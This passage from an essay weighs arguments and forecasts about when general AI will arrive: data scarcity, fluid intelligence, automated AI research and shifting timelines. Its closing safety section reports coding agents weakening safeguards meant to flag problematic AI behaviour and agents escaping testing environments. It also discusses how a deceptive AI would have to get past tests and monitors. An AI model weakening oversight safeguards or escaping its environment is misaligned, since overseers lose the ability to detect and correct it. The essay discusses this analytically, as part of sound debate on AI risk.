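3. That data is running out, or is scarce in many fields.
4. Data that AI generates can't replace it.
5. General intelligence requires an ability that models don't get from such data.
6. Nobody will find another source of that ability soon.

Someone can accept the first claim, reject any one of the others, and still expect general intelligence within a few years.

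### Extrapolating from past gains

Suppose a model's score on some test rises by 10 points each time developers train it on ten times as much human text, which they do every two years. That is 5 points a year, so anyone who extends the trend will expect another 25 points over the next five years. But if only five times as much text exists as the model has already been trained on, the score will rise by about 7 points (10 × log₁₀ 5) over the next 17 months and then stop. These numbers are invented, but they show that forecasters can't see the limit coming from the trend alone, because the trend looks the same whether text is plentiful or nearly gone.

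Tsvi suspects that many forecasts depend on the inference that because models do more tasks each year, they will soon do tasks that are truly new. He asked, "WHAT JUSTIFIES THIS INDUCTION??"

Demski's answer relies on AI companies changing their methods, not on the supply of text. They had done so twice in a few years, adding human ratings for ChatGPT in 2022 and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for o1 in 2024. The release of o1 persuaded Demski that the leading companies were willing to move on from a method when it stopped producing gains. Demski is also extrapolating, but from past inventions instead of data. There are only two of these inventions, and both improved models that had already learned from human text, so they don't show that companies can replace that kind of learning. Still, anyone who had forecast progress after 2024 from the supply of human text alone would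 have been much too pessimistic.

### If data sets the pace

Epoch AI has estimated that general-purpose human data will run out sometime between 2026 and 2032. One proponent of the "mostly crystallized" hypothesis, on which models improve mainly where they get more data, has described what might happen then. Progress in each field would depend on how easily companies could get more data for it:

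| Field | Source of new data | Likely progress |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, mathematics, digital games | Automatic generation and checking | Fast |
| Robotics | Simulated physics, though real homes vary a lot | Possibly fast |
| Business operations | Records from AI systems already at work | Good once companies collect them |
| Medicine and biology | Physical experiments | Slow and expensive |

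In this scenario, a model might handle a month-long programming project and still be unable to replace a senior researcher. AI companies would in effect have very good teams of assistants, but they would still have to run expensive experiments one after another, with only moderate help from AI in choosing them. Research might eventually go ten times faster, but only after years of hard work.

The slow period could also end suddenly. If someone found a method that learned from far less data, companies could immediately use it with all the computers and data they had built up for the less efficient method.

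This scenario assumes that generated data can't fill the gaps, which is already false in mathematics and programming. It might become false elsewhere if AI gets good at writing simulations. In parts of chemistry, scientists know the underlying physics and have a lot of data but poor intuitions, so an AI might work out useful principles without new experiments. Demski also thought that companies short of data could use methods from the BabyLM Challenge and build larger models, which generally learn more from the same text. The BabyLM results since then have been modest, so larger models seem more promising than those methods.

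The scenario's author gives it only about a 20% chance of seriously slowing progress, relative to the median forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. That is too small a chance to change a forecast much. Suppose general intelligence has a 60% chance of arriving by 2032 without the slowdown and a 10% chance with it. A 20% chance of the slowdown lowers the overall figure to 50%, and an 80% chance lowers it to 20%. Two people who agree on what would happen in the slower scenario could therefore give forecasts 30 points apart because they disagree about how likely it is.

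### Whether general intelligence needs the missing ability

An AI that can learn anything people can learn needs, by definition, something like fluid intelligence. But an AI might be able to do most of today's jobs without it, because it could make up for learning slowly by working much faster and more cheaply than a person.

The usual objection is that people in almost any job face new situations all the time. In a 2025 online argument about this, both sides cited self-driving cars. Defenders of the airplane view thought data from the driverless taxi company Waymo showed that its cars were already far safer than human drivers. Their opponent replied that Waymo limited where the cars could go and had people ready to help remotely. Both points can be true, because such a car automates a lot of driving even though it can't drive everywhere a person can.

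Forecasters use "general intelligence" to mean either the ability to learn anything or the ability to do most paid work. The claim that general intelligence requires fluid intelligence is strong under the first meaning but doubtful under the second.

### Letting AI find what is missing

The most important reply to the argument for later dates is that copied skill may be enough to automate AI research, even if models lack something. Automated researchers could then find what is missing. Much AI research consists of listing the obvious things to try next and trying them. Companies also train their models specifically for this work, so it should be among the last areas to run short of data.

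*AI 2027* had persuaded Demski that models don't need to improve evenly. If they keep getting better at the skills that speed up AI research, their other abilities can catch up later. Another forecaster agrees that current models have much weaker fluid intelligence than people, but still expects AI to fully automate AI research within about six years and to surpass people in fluid intelligence within about four years after that.

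Skeptics find this circular. If inventing fluid intelligence takes fluid intelligence, then automated researchers without much of it will get stuck at the same point as their designers. The reply is that the invention may take many competent experiments rather than one brilliant thought. Even if it takes a brilliant thought, human researchers will have more time to think once AI does the routine work. In either case, the reply holds only if ordinary research could find the missing piece.

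An audience member, Mateusz, raised a related objection with Demski, comparing the debate to whack-a-mole. Tsvi would name a shortcoming of language models, Demski would suggest a way around it, and Tsvi could name another. Mateusz argued that at some point Demski should expect shortcomings that nobody has named yet. People who worry about AI safety use the same reasoning against optimists who have a separate fix for every danger.

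Demski gave two answers. The first is that safety is hard because the first problem you miss with a superintelligent AI can kill you, whereas researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again as often as they like. The second is that people don't have to solve every problem themselves, because they only need to build AI that is good enough to take over the work.

Unlimited retries make success likely eventually, but not necessarily soon. Suppose ten problems remain, and each takes three years on average, some much longer than others. If researchers can work on all ten at once, they will solve the last one after about nine years on average.[^ten] If they discover each problem only after solving the previous one, they will need 30 years on average. Demski's other answer affects dates more, because AI that doubled the speed of research would halve both figures.

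How far AI can speed up research depends on the part of the work it can't do. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

Making 80% of the work ten times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of about 3.6. Even if that 80% took no time, the factor would be only 5. If the remaining 20% is coming up with new ideas, any speedup beyond that depends on whether AI can help with those too.

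### How much research AI does now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time the task would take a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

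The slower scenario implies that agents should do especially badly on longer tasks, which have less training data and require more adaptation. If an agent had the same chance of going wrong in every hour, doubling the length of a task would square its success rate, turning 46% into 21%. The agents actually succeeded 35% of the time, and their success rate grew proportionally faster on longer tasks than on shorter ones. Both results are mild evidence against the scenario. But researchers choose what to delegate and may hand over a long task only when it looks easy. OpenAI warned that changes in what they delegate could also explain some of the improvement since March. Eight hours is also very short compared with the time it takes to develop a new way of learning.

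Success rates varied widely by type of task, with 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Programming has more training data than almost any other field, so a shortage of data doesn't obviously explain the low figure. The company's private code may be full of complications that models never saw in training, as Byrnes would expect, or the tasks may be harder.

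These figures are weak evidence of who has the ideas. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that high-level planning was only a small part of the agents' work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers interviewed by OpenAI criticized the agents' judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas. If agents are starting to contribute ideas about pretraining, that matters more for the argument than the 46% figure, though "helped" could mean many things.

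OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep using the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team would do equally well with 60% of its people plus agents, the agents raise each person's output by about two-thirds. The respondents were guessing about a hypothetical trade, but this estimate is far below a tenfold speed-up.

An outside estimate for Anthropic is slightly higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at the company for over eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

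Outsiders can't check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, where even skeptics expect AI to do well. It shows that copied skill, with reinforcement learning added, can speed up the current kind of research, but not that such research leads to fluid intelligence.

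### Forecasts and their definitions

The best-documented forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events). The blogger Scott Alexander gives another detailed forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports François Chollet's view after GPT-6 Astra succeeded on his games.

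| Forecaster | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Demski (2025) | General intelligence that keeps improving itself, fast and without limit | About 50% by 2029 |
| Tsvi (2025) | AI that can come up with ideas for itself as people do | Not extremely likely before 2035 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
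| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Chollet (September 2026) | AI that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently | Sooner than he had thought, with no year reported |

The experts' dates, including 2050, assume that general intelligence will arrive before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying that 80% by the chance given for each date yields about a 20% chance of general intelligence by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

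Different definitions explain some of the spread in forecasts. The institute's experts were forecasting a system that excels in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one field with scarce data could delay the date by decades. Alexander's definition allows a system to fail at a tenth of jobs. He does give scarce data at the top of the human range as a reason his dates might be too early.

Demski's version is the most demanding, yet it has one of the earliest dates. Demski expects AI research to speed itself up, so the hardest fields would follow soon after the easy ones. People who doubt this expect progress field by field. This disagreement probably affects the dates more than the disagreement about how much fluid intelligence today's models have.

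None of these forecasts is very stable. Demski admits that his median is decades away when he has been talking with Tsvi, and single-digit years away when he has been talking with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

### How the forecasts have moved

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks several well-known forecasters' AGI timelines since 2023. Only one of them moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 did. The essay also warns that a rational forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because anyone who expects to change their date later should change it now.

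The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecast dates only slightly earlier. Its model forecasts a milestone narrower than general intelligence, an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. An AI could reach that milestone with very little fluid intelligence, so a skeptic could accept the date and still deny that general intelligence would soon follow.

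Chollet's revision matters more to this debate because he designed his tests to give little credit for stored knowledge. Pixel Magazine, summarizing an article in The Decoder, reports that he found that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted. ARC Prize is now looking for ways to test AI's ability to improve itself.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered before Astra's result and the autumn's mathematical proofs, so its forecasts may already be outdated. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person up to 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours. But software is the field where data is easiest to generate, so the panel could be too cautious about programming and still be about right on everything else,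 including the 2050 date.

### What it would mean for safety

The proponent of the slower scenario thinks weak fluid intelligence is very good for safety while it lasts. An AI that wanted to deceive its developers would have to get past safety tests, other AIs that monitor it, and the security around its computers. Doing all this undetected may take very good general reasoning. An AI that is brilliant at programming but poor at handling unfamiliar situations would probably make a mistake somewhere.

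Events in 2026 make the optimistic view less comforting. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. California has also sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from testing environments. OpenAI did find out about the weakened safeguards, which fits the optimistic view. But breaking into computers is a technical skill with plenty of training data, so an AI could do a lot of damage that way using mostly crystallized intelligence.

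A slow period could also end badly. Researchers have developed most of their safety methods on language models, and those methods may not work on a system that learns differently. The good behavior of today's models would then be little evidence that such a system is safe. Google DeepMind's approach to safety assumes that general capabilities won't make large, sudden jumps, but a much more efficient learning method might cause one. Such a method would also be easier to steal than a finished model, because a thief might need only the idea.

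Automated research may help with safety less than it helps with capabilities. Alexander points out that making AI share human values is partly a philosophical problem, unlike the objective tasks with plenty of data that companies train models on. He also sees reasons for hope, because some safety research has fairly clear measures of success, and skill at machine learning should partly carry over to safety work. But if models are good mainly at what developers can check, they could discover a more efficient way to learn long before anyone knows how to make the resulting AI safe.

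[^ten]: The average wait for the last of ten problems is 3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10), or 8.8 years, if each unsolved problem is as likely to be solved at one moment as at any other.
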